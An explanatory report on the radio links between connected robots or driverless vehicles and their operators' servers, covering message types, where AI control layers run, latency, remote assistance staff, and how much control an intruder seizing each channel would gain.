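# Wireless links between mobile robots and data centres, and the risk of remote takeover

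## What passes between a robot and its data centre

A connected robot is a mobile machine that exchanges data by radio with remote computers while it works. Examples include sidewalk delivery robots, warehouse vehicles, drones, driverless taxis and humanoids. The remote computers, called servers, are usually in a data centre, where they store the data the robots send and assign tasks to the robots. The company or public body that runs the robots and servers is the operator. All the robots that share the same servers make up a fleet.

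Operators have good commercial reasons for the link, chiefly that it lets one person look after many machines, but it also gives outsiders a possible way in. A control channel is any path by which a message from outside can change what a robot does, and a robot may have several. Remote takeover means control of a robot's movement, from a distance, by someone its owner did not authorise. The danger depends partly on who can get a message into a control channel and partly on the message's command authority, which is how much of the robot's behaviour it can determine. Command authority ranges from choosing a destination to moving a single joint.

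### The parts of a connected robot

Sidewalk delivery robots are a useful example because one operator, Serve Robotics, is publicly traded and has to describe its business to investors. Its 2025 annual report says it had more than 2,000 robots at the end of that year. They deliver restaurant meals for Uber Eats and DoorDash. Each robot has cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An onboard computer runs AI models that identify sidewalks, crossings, traffic signals and pedestrians, and predict where anything moving will go next. Electric motors drive the wheels at up to 11 miles per hour (18 km/h). A modem connects the robot to the internet and the operator's servers through the mobile phone network.

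Other robots use Wi-Fi or satellite links instead of the phone network, or in addition to it. Many also have a short-range setup radio, usually Bluetooth, which the owner uses to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. This radio is a second control channel that does not pass through the data centre.

How much the onboard computer does alone varies by maker. Coco Robotics (2026), a competitor of Serve, claims that its newest robots process their data on board without relying on cloud connections. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026) that Serve's robots also drive themselves most of the time, but request help from a remote pilot or a worker on the street when they get stuck or somebody attacks them. Serve told investors in its *Form 10-K* for 2024 that the data networks used for remote supervision "frequently fail, slow down or get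 interrupted", and gave this as a reason for putting collision avoidance on the robot.

Humanoids are more complicated inside. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of 89 studies of humanoid security, divides the machine into seven layers. From bottom to top, they are the motors and mechanical structure, sensing, data processing, middleware (the software that passes messages between a robot's programs), decision-making, applications and the interface with people. Security problems in the reviewed studies clustered at the boundaries between layers. The radio link is one such boundary, and a message that has crossed it may still have to cross several others before any motor turns.

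### One message up and one message down

Delivery companies do not usually publish the messages their robots exchange with servers. Makers of factory and warehouse robots have an open standard, VDA 5050, from the German car industry association VDA and the engineering association VDMA. Its third version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), describes in detail the messages between robots and "fleet control", the program on the operator's servers that organises the robots.

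A robot sends the data centre telemetry, which is data about itself and its surroundings. In VDA 5050, the main telemetry message is the state message. In it, the onboard computer reports the last point on the route that the robot passed, the points still ahead, the progress of any task such as lifting a load, any errors, and whether the robot is driving automatically or under manual control. The robot sends the message by radio to a broker, a server program that forwards each message to every program subscribed to its topic. Fleet control receives the state messages because it subscribes to the state topic. The robot sends each one only once and does not check that it arrived, so if a message is lost to bad reception, fleet control waits for the next one. If the robot drops off the network unexpectedly, the broker notifies fleet control.

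Serve's sidewalk robots stream video to remote supervisors, and anyone who can read that traffic can see the street around the robot. The robots also report their presence and status to the delivery platforms.

The main message from the data centre to a robot is the order. Fleet control holds a map of the whole site as a network of points and connecting lines. It selects the stretch that one robot should travel and publishes a list of its points and lines under the order topic. The broker passes the list on, the onboard computer works out the robot's position, and the robot sets off. VDA also provides a separate message for actions that a robot must carry out at once.

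Orders can give fleet control different amounts of authority over a robot's movement. A freely navigating robot, one that plans its own path, normally receives only the points and fills in the movement between them, but if fleet control includes an exact trajectory, the robot has to follow it. A robot that loses contact with the broker also keeps its order and continues to the last point that fleet control has released.

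VDA 5050 does not cover cybersecurity, including secure communication. Whoever configures the broker is responsible for protecting the messages. Forging an order could therefore be much harder in one warehouse than in another, even if both fully comply with the standard.

### Messages ranked by command authority

The table ranks the main kinds of downward message from least to most command authority. The ranking assumes that everything works as its designers intended.

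| Message | What it decides | What remains with the robot | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map data | The routes and closed zones from which the robot plans | Every movement; the sensors may contradict the map | Zone sets and map downloads in the standard from VDA |
| A destination | Where the robot goes | Path, speed and avoidance of obstacles | A delivery order to a robot run by Serve Robotics |
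| Advice on a blocked road | How to get past one obstacle | Steering and braking while it follows the advice | A remote worker confirms that the robot may go round a parked van |
| Direct steering or joint commands | The movement itself, moment by moment | Emergency braking and other fixed limits, if the robot has them | A remote person drives the robot back onto the pavement |
| A software update | How the robot interprets all the messages above | Whatever separate hardware enforces | A new version of the driving software |

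Messages that leave more of the driving to the robot are not always less harmful. A destination leaves nearly all of it to the robot, but sending the same destination to a few hundred robots could block a street.

The last row of the table covers over-the-air updates, which deliver new software to the robot through its wireless link. Every other message in the table is input to software already on the robot, which can ignore, limit or overrule it. Serve, for example, designed its robot to override a remote supervisor's command and brake if the command puts the robot on course for a collision. An update does not steer the robot directly, but it can replace the program that does the overriding. It can also raise a speed limit, change the list of senders whose commands the robot accepts, or schedule a movement for later, and these changes last after the link is lost. Surve and colleagues list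 over-the-air update channels among the features that make humanoids a different security problem from older industrial machines.

Whether an update gives an attacker more control than any other message depends on which parts of the robot it can change. Some updates replace only a map viewer or one AI model. Some robots have a safety controller, a separate onboard computer or circuit that limits movement regardless of the main computer's commands. If the wireless link cannot rewrite this controller, its limits survive a malicious update. Serve fits its robots with a mechanical brake that stops them when power, electronics or computing fail, but software altered by an attacker may not trigger it, because the computer can keep working normally while running the attacker's instructions.

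### Encryption, authentication, authorisation and root access

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A person nearby who records a delivery robot's encrypted video gets meaningless numbers instead of a picture.

Authentication means checking who sent a message. A robot that authenticates its orders discards any route that lacks a valid digital signature from the operator's servers.

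Authorisation determines whether a sender may give a particular command to a particular robot. A restaurant's tablet might be allowed to report that a meal is on board, but not to send the robot to another district.

Root access is unrestricted control of a computer's operating system. Someone with root access to a robot's main computer can delete the program that caps its speed.

Each of these protections can fail while the others still work. Encryption does not help if an impostor is at the other end of the link. An employee who logs in under her own name passes authentication, and only authorisation limits what she can do next. Losing control of root access is the most serious failure because the other checks are usually programs on the same computer, and whoever controls the operating system can switch them off. Serve states that encrypted communication and secure authentication protect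 the data and software on its robots from unauthorised access. This is the company's own general assurance, and it does not specify how finely the system divides permissions among the people and programs that already have legitimate access.

### Four results of an attack

News reports tend to describe any successful attack on a robot as a hack or a hijacking. The word covers at least four results.

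Spying means that the attacker reads the telemetry, including pictures, sound or maps of a building, without affecting how the robot moves. Stopping means that the attacker can halt the robot or keep it from working, but cannot choose where it goes. Misdirection means that the attacker supplies a false destination, map or piece of advice, which the robot's own software follows while still braking for pedestrians. Full control means that the attacker directs the robot's movements and can bypass its onboard limits. Only misdirection and full control clearly amount to remote takeover. Stopping is a borderline case, though it may be serious enough for a fleet on public streets.

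Spying through a robot, driving it and fully controlling it each require separate evidence. A researcher who displays a picture from a stranger's robot has demonstrated spying, but has only inferred that the same account could send driving commands until someone uses it to move the robot. Root access is stronger evidence, but it does not amount to full control if a safety controller stands between the hacked computer and the motors.

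Published summaries often fail to separate the secret transmission of a robot's sensor data from physical control of the robot. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview by a company that sells security intelligence, covers both within a few paragraphs, with flaws in the Chinese maker Unitree's machines as its main examples. The underlying findings come from different researchers and show different things. Nearly all come from people looking for flaws rather than criminals exploiting them. In August 2025, Surve and colleagues, who had catalogued 39 kinds of attack, knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids.

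### Who may be at the far end

A robot that receives a valid command has no independent means of telling who wanted it sent. At least six kinds of controller are possible:

- The operator, which may in turn pass on requests from others. A Serve robot sets off because a customer has ordered a meal through a delivery platform.
- The manufacturer, if it keeps a connection of its own after the sale, for instance to diagnose faults and send updates.
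- An intruder who has stolen a password or found a flaw in the servers, the network or the robot.
- A dishonest employee of the operator, the manufacturer or one of their suppliers, with access that is perfectly genuine.
- A government, which may compel a company to hand over data or send a command, or may break in like any other intruder.
- An AI system that chooses the commands, with or without a person who reviews them.

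The categories overlap. Recorded Future describes a fictional munitions company that buys 100 humanoids from an overseas vendor. As soon as the robots start up, they send pictures, sound and floor plans to servers in the country of manufacture, and the material then reaches a state-backed group. This is spying through the manufacturer's own channel by robots that are working as built, so a defence against forged commands would not prevent it. Later in the scenario, intruders misdirect the robots: agents within Bluetooth range order one into a restricted area, and the command spreads to others nearby.

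The AI system differs less from present practice than it sounds. The fleet control software that VDA describes already assigns orders, calculates routes, clears traffic jams and sends robots to recharge. People set it up and supervise it without typing each command.

### An invented fleet of 10,000 robots

Operators rarely publish the figures needed to work out how far a single fault could spread, so the example here is an invented fleet. One operator runs 10,000 identical delivery robots, 1,000 in each of ten cities. They all run the same software, connect to the same servers over the mobile phone network and accept over-the-air updates. Their top speed is 5 metres per second, about the same as that of Serve's current model. Each robot sends one status message a second. The operator has 100 remote supervisors on duty at any time, and each can steer only one robot at once.

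The fleet is about five times the size of Serve's at the end of 2025. That is large but plausible, since Coco Robotics also expected to have thousands of robots by the end of 2026. The other figures are assumptions chosen to keep the sums simple.

With these numbers, the servers receive 10,000 status messages a second, and a robot at full speed travels 5 metres between reports. The supervisors, all working at once, can steer 100 robots, or 1% of the fleet. An intruder who steals one supervisor's login and gains only that supervisor's normal powers can steer one robot. An intruder who can issue orders from the servers may be able to give all 10,000 robots a new destination, and one who can issue updates may be able to change how they all drive. The number of supervisors sets the 1% limit on steering, so the limit would no longer hold if software on the servers did the steering.

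## How control is divided between the robot and the data centre

Software in a data centre can steer a robot directly if the movement does not need very quick corrections. A humanoid that starts to tip over has a fraction of a second to shift its weight, but it can take a second or more to decide which cup to pick up. Engineers therefore split control into layers that run at different speeds and keep the fast layers on the robot, while the slow ones can run almost anywhere.

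### Fast layers and slow layers

*Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid maker Figure, describes three layers of control. The lowest handles balance and contact with the ground and with objects. It is a small neural network with 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up an AI model) and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. The middle layer takes in camera images, touch and joint positions, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. The top layer interprets the scene, processes requests in ordinary language and puts tasks in order. In the first version of Helix, from 2025, the top layer ran seven to nine times a second.

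Other humanoids have a similar structure, but their layers run at different speeds. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a vision-and-language layer on top of a learned whole-body controller as one of two designs that have emerged. The upper layer is usually a vision-language-action model, or action model for short, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *OpenHLM* (2026) gives 10 commands a second as typical for this layer. In *CLIFT* (2026), researchers ran a Google action model on Unitree's G1 humanoid. The model set target angles for the arms and hands, but for the legs it gave only a walking velocity and a heading. A separate controller worked out the leg movements and kept the robot upright.

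A higher layer of control can handle planning and conversation. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that talks with people, breaks a request into steps and passes each step to an action model.

The balance layer cannot easily run outside the robot. Helix 02 needs a balance command every millisecond. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a network latency (the delay between sending a message and its arrival) of 13 milliseconds for one remotely controlled mobile robot, over a wired connection in perfect conditions. Helix 02 would need thirteen balance commands in that time, and radio links usually have longer and less regular delays. The same delay barely affects a planner that starts a new step every few seconds.

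One reason to move the slow layers off the robot is that models with billions of parameters need powerful processors, which are hard to fit on a mobile robot. *RoboECC* (2026), which splits an action model between robot and cloud, reports that real-time control requires more than 30 actions a second, while an unoptimised model produces three to five. Cost is another reason. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) argues for running the action model for many robots in a factory on a single local server.

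### One cycle of off-board inference

Off-board inference means running the AI model that chooses the robot's actions on a distant computer. *TANGO* (2026), a system for walking a humanoid through cluttered spaces, works this way. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The robot's cameras, one facing forward and one facing down, take pictures. The robot streams them to a server along with the measured state of its body, which takes about 20 milliseconds.
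2. The server feeds the pictures, the body state and a navigation instruction into the action model.
3. The model returns a batch of future movements, which researchers call an action chunk.
4. The robot carries out 15 of these movements at 30 a second. An onboard controller turns each one into motor commands and maintains balance. Half a second later the server runs the model again on newer pictures.

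The network is only one source of delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured the others on a real robot. A camera image took about 50 milliseconds to reach the program that needed it, the model took about 62 milliseconds, and the motors took another 15 to respond. These delays total roughly 127 milliseconds, not counting the network.

Suppose that a robot carries out 50 actions a second, one every 20 milliseconds, and that 0.2 seconds pass between taking a picture and receiving the batch based on it. Black and colleagues define the delay in actions as the total waiting time divided by the time per action, rounded down:

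d = ⌊0.2 s ÷ 0.02 s⌋ = 10

A batch of 50 actions covers one second. The first 10 arrive after the moments they were meant for, which leaves 40 that the robot can use. If the server sent one action at a time, every action would arrive too late.

### How batches hide the delay

The simplest method is for the robot to finish one batch of actions, stop, and wait for the next. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes an industrial arm that carried out 25 actions at 20 a second, then paused until the server replied. Including the pauses, it averaged 17.7 actions a second when round trips took 0.11 seconds, and 5.0 when they took 3.65 seconds.

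A better method is to request the next batch early. With a delay of 10 actions, the robot sends its new pictures when 10 actions remain from the old batch. It carries those out while the server works, then starts the new batch at the eleventh action, so the arm never stops. For a batch of 50, the robot can carry out from 10 to 40 actions before switching. With fewer than 10, it would run out while waiting for the server, and with more than 40, the batch would be too short.

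However, consecutive batches can conflict. For example, if one takes the hand over an obstacle and the next takes it underneath, switching between them causes a violent jerk. Black and colleagues solved this problem with a method called real-time chunking. The model treats the 10 actions that the robot will carry out anyway as fixed and generates the rest of the new batch to follow from them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

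They tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including striking a match and plugging in a network cable, over 480 trials. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay, real-time chunking lost no speed or accuracy overall, while the stop-and-wait method got steadily slower. A third approach, averaging the old and new batches, shook the arms so badly at these delays that it triggered the robot's protective stop. The added delays were fixed, but on a mobile phone network the delay varies and some messages never arrive, so the result probably slightly overstates how well remote control would work.

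### Old pictures and moving objects

Batches keep the robot moving, but every action is still based on an old picture. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) gives the worst-case age of that picture as the delay plus the number of actions carried out from each batch. With a delay of 10 actions and 25 carried out per batch, the last action may depend on a picture 35 actions old, which is 0.7 seconds at 50 actions a second. If somebody steps in front of the robot during that time, any quicker reaction has to come from the robot itself. *FASTER* (2026) similarly criticises most work on real-time action models for pursuing smooth movement and neglecting reaction.

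Delay hardly matters when objects stay still. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, simulated a robot arm with delays of up to 250 milliseconds and found that 200 milliseconds changed the success rate by only a few percentage points when the target was almost still. When the target moved at 10 centimetres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate for setting a bowl down on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. The success rate for picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

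The plate task suffers because the robot has to place the bowl within a 3-centimetre zone, and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. Overlapping the batches did not reliably fix this at 200 milliseconds. It did help where pauses were the main problem, raising success at dropping a packet into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%. The three main models in these tests were trained on scenes in which nothing moved by itself, and models trained on moving objects might cope better.

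Wen and colleagues also compared running the same model in different places, using measured processor times and assumed network delays. The task was to set the bowl on a plate moving at 7.5 centimetres a second.

| Where the model runs | Total latency | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Computer on the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Dedicated server nearby, over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server, over 5G | 43 ms | 82.0% |
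| Cloud server, over a slow connection | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The nearby server did better than the robot's own computer because its faster processor saved more time than the Wi-Fi link added. An operator with good coverage may therefore run the model on a server instead of on the robot, to improve performance as well as to save money.

It is not clear whether designers will move more of the control to data centres or keep it on the robot. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that delays will grow as models get larger and move to remote computers. *TurboVLA* (2026), by contrast, presents a small action model that runs 32 times a second in less than 1 gigabyte of memory on a desktop graphics card. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), the large vision-and-language part no longer delays the fast part, so the control rate stayed the same as the large part grew from 0.8 billion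 to 8 billion parameters. This makes a large, slow model easier to use, whether it runs on the robot or in a data centre.

This latency gives little protection against remote takeover. The onboard layers that let an operator control a robot over a slow link would also let an intruder send movement commands in batches and leave the balancing to the robot.

### Documented designs compared

Google and Figure have published more than most companies about how control is divided between the robot and the data centre, but Google has disclosed less about its 2026 models than about its earlier ones.

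| Design | Where it runs | Parameters | Latency | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (Google, 2023) | Cloud | 55 billion; smaller version 5 billion | About 0.3 to 1 second per action; 0.2 for the smaller version (from the rate) | 1 to 3 a second; about 5 |
| Gemini Robotics (Google, March 2025) | Large part in the cloud, small part on the robot | No figure given | Under 160 ms for the cloud part, about 250 ms in all | 50 actions a second |
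| Gemini Robotics On-Device (Google, June 2025) | Robot | No figure given | No network delay | No figure given |
| Helix (Figure, 2025) | Robot | 7 billion and 80 million | No network delay | 7 to 9 a second for the large part, 200 for the small |
| Helix 02 (Figure, 2026) | Robot | 10 million for the balance layer | No network delay | 200 joint targets and 1,000 balance commands a second |
| Gemini Robotics 2 (Google, July 2026) | Not stated | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given |
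| Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner (Google, July 2026) | Google's servers | No figure given | No figure given | Calls other software as needed |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (Google, July 2026) | Robot | No figure given | No network delay | No figure given |

In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) recommends On-Device 2 for robots that must work without an internet connection. This suggests that the main action model normally uses an internet connection, but Parada does not confirm this in the announcement.

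Models that run on board have been somewhat less capable. Google tested how well its 2025 models learned seven new tasks from fewer than 100 examples each. A chart in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) shows that the On-Device version succeeded about 68% of the time and the flagship 80%. The gap is small enough that a robot with poor reception may well do better with the onboard model.

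### What control of the link would give an intruder

How a design divides the control layers between the robot and the data centre largely determines how much control an intruder would gain over the robot. The analysis below is based on the published designs, not on attacks on them. It assumes that the intruder has already defeated any encryption and authentication on the link, or controls the remote model itself.

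RT-2 would have given an attacker the most control. *RT-2* (2023) describes a cloud service that controlled robots directly over the network, so anyone who took over the service could have chosen each movement. The robot's own controllers would only have decided how to drive the motors to make that movement. One service also controlled several robots, so a single altered model could have misdirected all of them.

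In the first Gemini Robotics, a large model in the cloud interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small decoder on the robot produces the movements. Someone who tampered with the link would have to send data that the decoder could use, which is harder than sending a joint angle. Someone who controlled the cloud model could avoid this difficulty by replacing the instruction. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) presents the decoder as a way to compensate for the cloud's delay, not as a check on whether a movement is a good idea.

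An intruder who controlled the server in TANGO could send body movements to the humanoid in half-second batches, while the onboard controller would decide how to carry them out without falling. TANGO also has a web page that serves as a second control channel, in some respects a more convenient one. Staff use it to type navigation instructions, watch the robot's view and send control signals to both the action model and the onboard controller.

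A balance layer can keep a humanoid on its feet while an intruder walks it into somebody. According to Figure, its balance network receives the state of the joints and the motion of the body, but no camera images. Other onboard limits may intervene. In the tests by Black and colleagues, the protective stop halted violent shaking, but a smooth movement in the wrong direction might not have triggered it.

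A remote planner such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 can use only the robot functions that the developer lets it call. Hansen and Xu connected it to Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and let it use Spot's navigation and arm functions to fetch a snack. An intruder in control of the planner could have sent Spot somewhere else or made it pick up something else, while Spot's own software still handled the walking. Hansen and Xu also report that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This safety feature is part of the remote model, so an intruder who controlled the model could remove it. To guard against that, an operator needs a separate way to stop the robot, built into the robot itself.

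An intruder who controls only the link can do the least with Helix. Figure's *Helix* describes the 2025 version, in which the large part of the model passes its goal to the fast part through memory inside the robot, so no stream of movement commands crosses the network for an intruder to replace. The intruder would have to get into the robot's computer or use whatever input the robot still accepts from outside.

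### Why an onboard model remains exposed

A robot that runs its model on board still needs instructions. Google DeepMind's technical summary *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text among the model's inputs and robot actions as its output. If the text comes from a phone app or the operator's servers, anyone who can alter it can choose the robot's task. The onboard model would still work out the movements, so an attacker could misdirect the robot but not fully control it.

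An intruder could still do a lot by misdirecting the robot. Figure's examples of instructions for Helix 02 include "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". In one demonstration, the robot spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, in 61 separate actions, without human help. An intruder who started a task of that length would not need the link again until the task ended, but with off-board inference they would have to keep supplying batches that typically last between half a second and two seconds.

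To keep a robot safe, Google DeepMind recommends combining the action model with a separate reasoning model that judges the safety of what the robot is asked to do, low-level controllers for balance, force and avoiding collisions, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. The company offers its latest reasoning model, ER 2, through its servers. An operator who uses ER 2 to judge safety therefore gives a data centre a role in controlling a robot whose movements need no network.

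Software updates are the other way an attacker could take control, and they can change deeper layers of the robot's control system. Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*, which is investor research, reports that Figure updates its deployed robots over the air. Figure itself claims only that Helix "learns and improves over time", which is consistent with regular updates but does not prove that they arrive wirelessly. If an update can replace the middle layer, it can change how the robot responds to every instruction, and if it can also replace the balance layer, it could make the robot fall.

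A malicious change to a neural network may also be hard to spot. Figure's balance network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An engineer can spot a raised speed limit by reading the code, but not if the change is spread over 10 million parameters. Engineers would have to find it by testing the robot's behaviour, or prevent it by checking where the update came from before installing it.

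If the servers for the invented fleet of 10,000 robots ran the action model and sent each robot a batch of actions every half-second, they would send 20,000 batches a second. An intruder who controlled the model could affect every batch. Moving the model onto the robots would end that traffic, but false instructions and updates could still reach the whole fleet.

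## Remote assistance and remote driving of autonomous vehicles

Driverless taxis and trucks run their driving software on board, but the companies that operate them also employ people to help from a distance. When the software cannot resolve a situation, the vehicle sends a request to an office, where someone answers it. In remote assistance, that person advises the vehicle while it continues to drive itself, whereas in remote driving they steer, brake and accelerate. An intruder who took over the control channel for either one would gain whatever command authority the company gives its staff.

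Companies disclosed little about this work until early 2026, when US senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the remote staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. The other six also described their staff as advisers, although Tesla's can drive the car as well.

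### How a request for assistance works

The replies from Waymo and Motional describe much the same sequence:

1. The driving software meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. The vehicle sends camera pictures to an assistance centre, along with a question or a plan for approval.
2. At Waymo, software assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of task.
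3. The agent looks at the scene and responds with a yes or no, an approval, or a suggested path around the obstacle.
4. The driving software checks the response against what the sensors show at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another vehicle.

Waymo says its agents respond to a request in "a matter of seconds" on average. Meanwhile, the car's software stays in control and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. Motional's cars stop first. As an example of the fourth step, Waymo cites a video in which one of its cars held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The video shows the check working in one case, which Waymo chose.

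Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay than remote assistance, because steering requires a continuous picture and a steady flow of commands. In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and they can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that is close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo says nobody had used the tool outside training as of February 2026.

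### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Markey (2026) sent each company 14 questions on 3 February, including how often staff intervene, where they work and how long messages take. His office made further inquiries and published the findings as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The investigation relied mainly on the companies' own statements, and the report describes no vehicle tests.

The day after Markey sent his letters, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he confirmed Waymo had remote staff in the Philippines but could not say how many. He also told senators that nobody could hack into a Waymo car and drive it remotely. SecureWorld points out that this leaves open whether somebody could tamper with the guidance the car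 receives.

Two weeks later, Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, and that about half of its agents worked in the Philippines. Those agents must hold a Philippine driving licence, but not an American one. Waymo trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex cases, such as collisions, for a team in the United States. None of the other six companies uses overseas staff.

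| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, tell the car to move or stop | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
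| Tesla | Advise, change the destination, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths, creep a stopped car off the road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the rate a trade secret and said requests per mile were falling. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because companies do not measure them in a standard way. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but did not give the total.

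Waymo's staffing numbers are not enough to work out the request rate either. Assuming each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause could answer 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week, so its staff could answer about one request for every 3 miles. The actual rate could be far lower.

### How far a car travels while it waits

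A car moving at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. Assuming that the delay is the same in both directions, the distance it travels between sending a picture and receiving the response is its speed multiplied by twice the one-way latency. For Waymo's two groups of agents, that gives:

- United States: 13.9 × 2 × 0.15 = 4.2 metres
- Philippines: 13.9 × 2 × 0.25 = 6.9 metres

The car therefore travels about 4 or 7 metres, not counting the time the agent takes to think. If the agent took three seconds to decide, the car would travel another 42 metres, far more than the difference between American and Philippine staff. The delay may also differ by direction. Motional's two figures add up to 0.38 seconds, or 5.3 metres, and most of that time is spent getting the picture to the agent.

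Markey's office argues that overseas staff add risk because the delay is longer. Waymo replies that network routing matters more than physical distance, and notes that its two American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Its overseas latency is still two-thirds higher than theirs. That difference would be a serious objection to remote driving from overseas. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. A remote adviser has more time to respond than a remote driver, especially when the car has already stopped.

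### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 gives reason to doubt this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

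An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to wait. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

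A vehicle can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors clearly show, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. In Austin, the car had asked the agent to identify the thing that should have kept it waiting, so the wrong answer probably did not conflict with anything the software had detected with confidence. The companies' safeguard may therefore work well against a path that leads into an obstacle, but poorly against a false answer about what the sensors are detecting. The onboard software was not a dependable check on this point, since Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after other cars passed stopped school buses.

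Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or received outdated pictures. Neither explanation fits well, since the agent was in Michigan and the car was stopped in front of a bus with its signals on. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding in its headline, because the NTSB's account is preliminary and does not determine a probable cause.

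### Whether an assistant is a driver

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, accepts that Waymo's agents do not fully control its cars. But in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that they still do part of the driving, because driving includes recognising what is on the road, such as the colour of a traffic light. He says an agent's answer to a question of that kind contributed to a reported Waymo mishap.

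Waymo told the Senate that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving and that human guidance is only one additional input. Koopman replies that being in charge of a task does not mean doing all of it, and that an accelerator pedal is also only one input to a modern car's computer. He suggests that during a request for guidance the car temporarily drops from Level 4 to Level 2 on SAE International's driving automation scale. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within its permitted area, while a Level 2 vehicle needs constant human supervision.

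Waymo has a good answer to the point about Level 2, because its agents respond to individual requests and do not supervise the car continuously. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. However, Koopman objects to the industry's definition of remote assistance, so an audit against that definition cannot answer his objection.

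Koopman is mainly concerned with whether the car and the assistant are safe enough together. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. Because this figure includes the effects of any help from staff, it is relevant evidence of how safe the two are together, although it comes from Waymo itself. It covers ordinary operation, so it cannot show how the cars would cope with deliberately false advice.

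### Licences and other rules

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. According to Markey's letter, Florida requires remote operators to hold a driving licence and was the only state that required them to be in the country. Markey's office said he would soon introduce a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff and on latency.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the testing rules' requirements for remote drivers and assistants, including qualifications and training, to companies whose vehicles are past the testing stage. A company applying for a permit must also explain how it handles cybersecurity. A draft of the testing rules, the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines cybersecurity to include the protection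 of remote assistance systems.

The same draft defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, and counts recognising and classifying objects as part of that task. On a literal reading, the agent who answered the question about the school bus was doing some of the driving, as Koopman would argue. The draft separately defines remote assistants as people who provide information or advice. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department changed both definitions to match SAE's standard after companies objected to earlier versions. The NTSB cites the same standard and calls the Austin exchange remote assistance, so California will probably treat such answers the same way.

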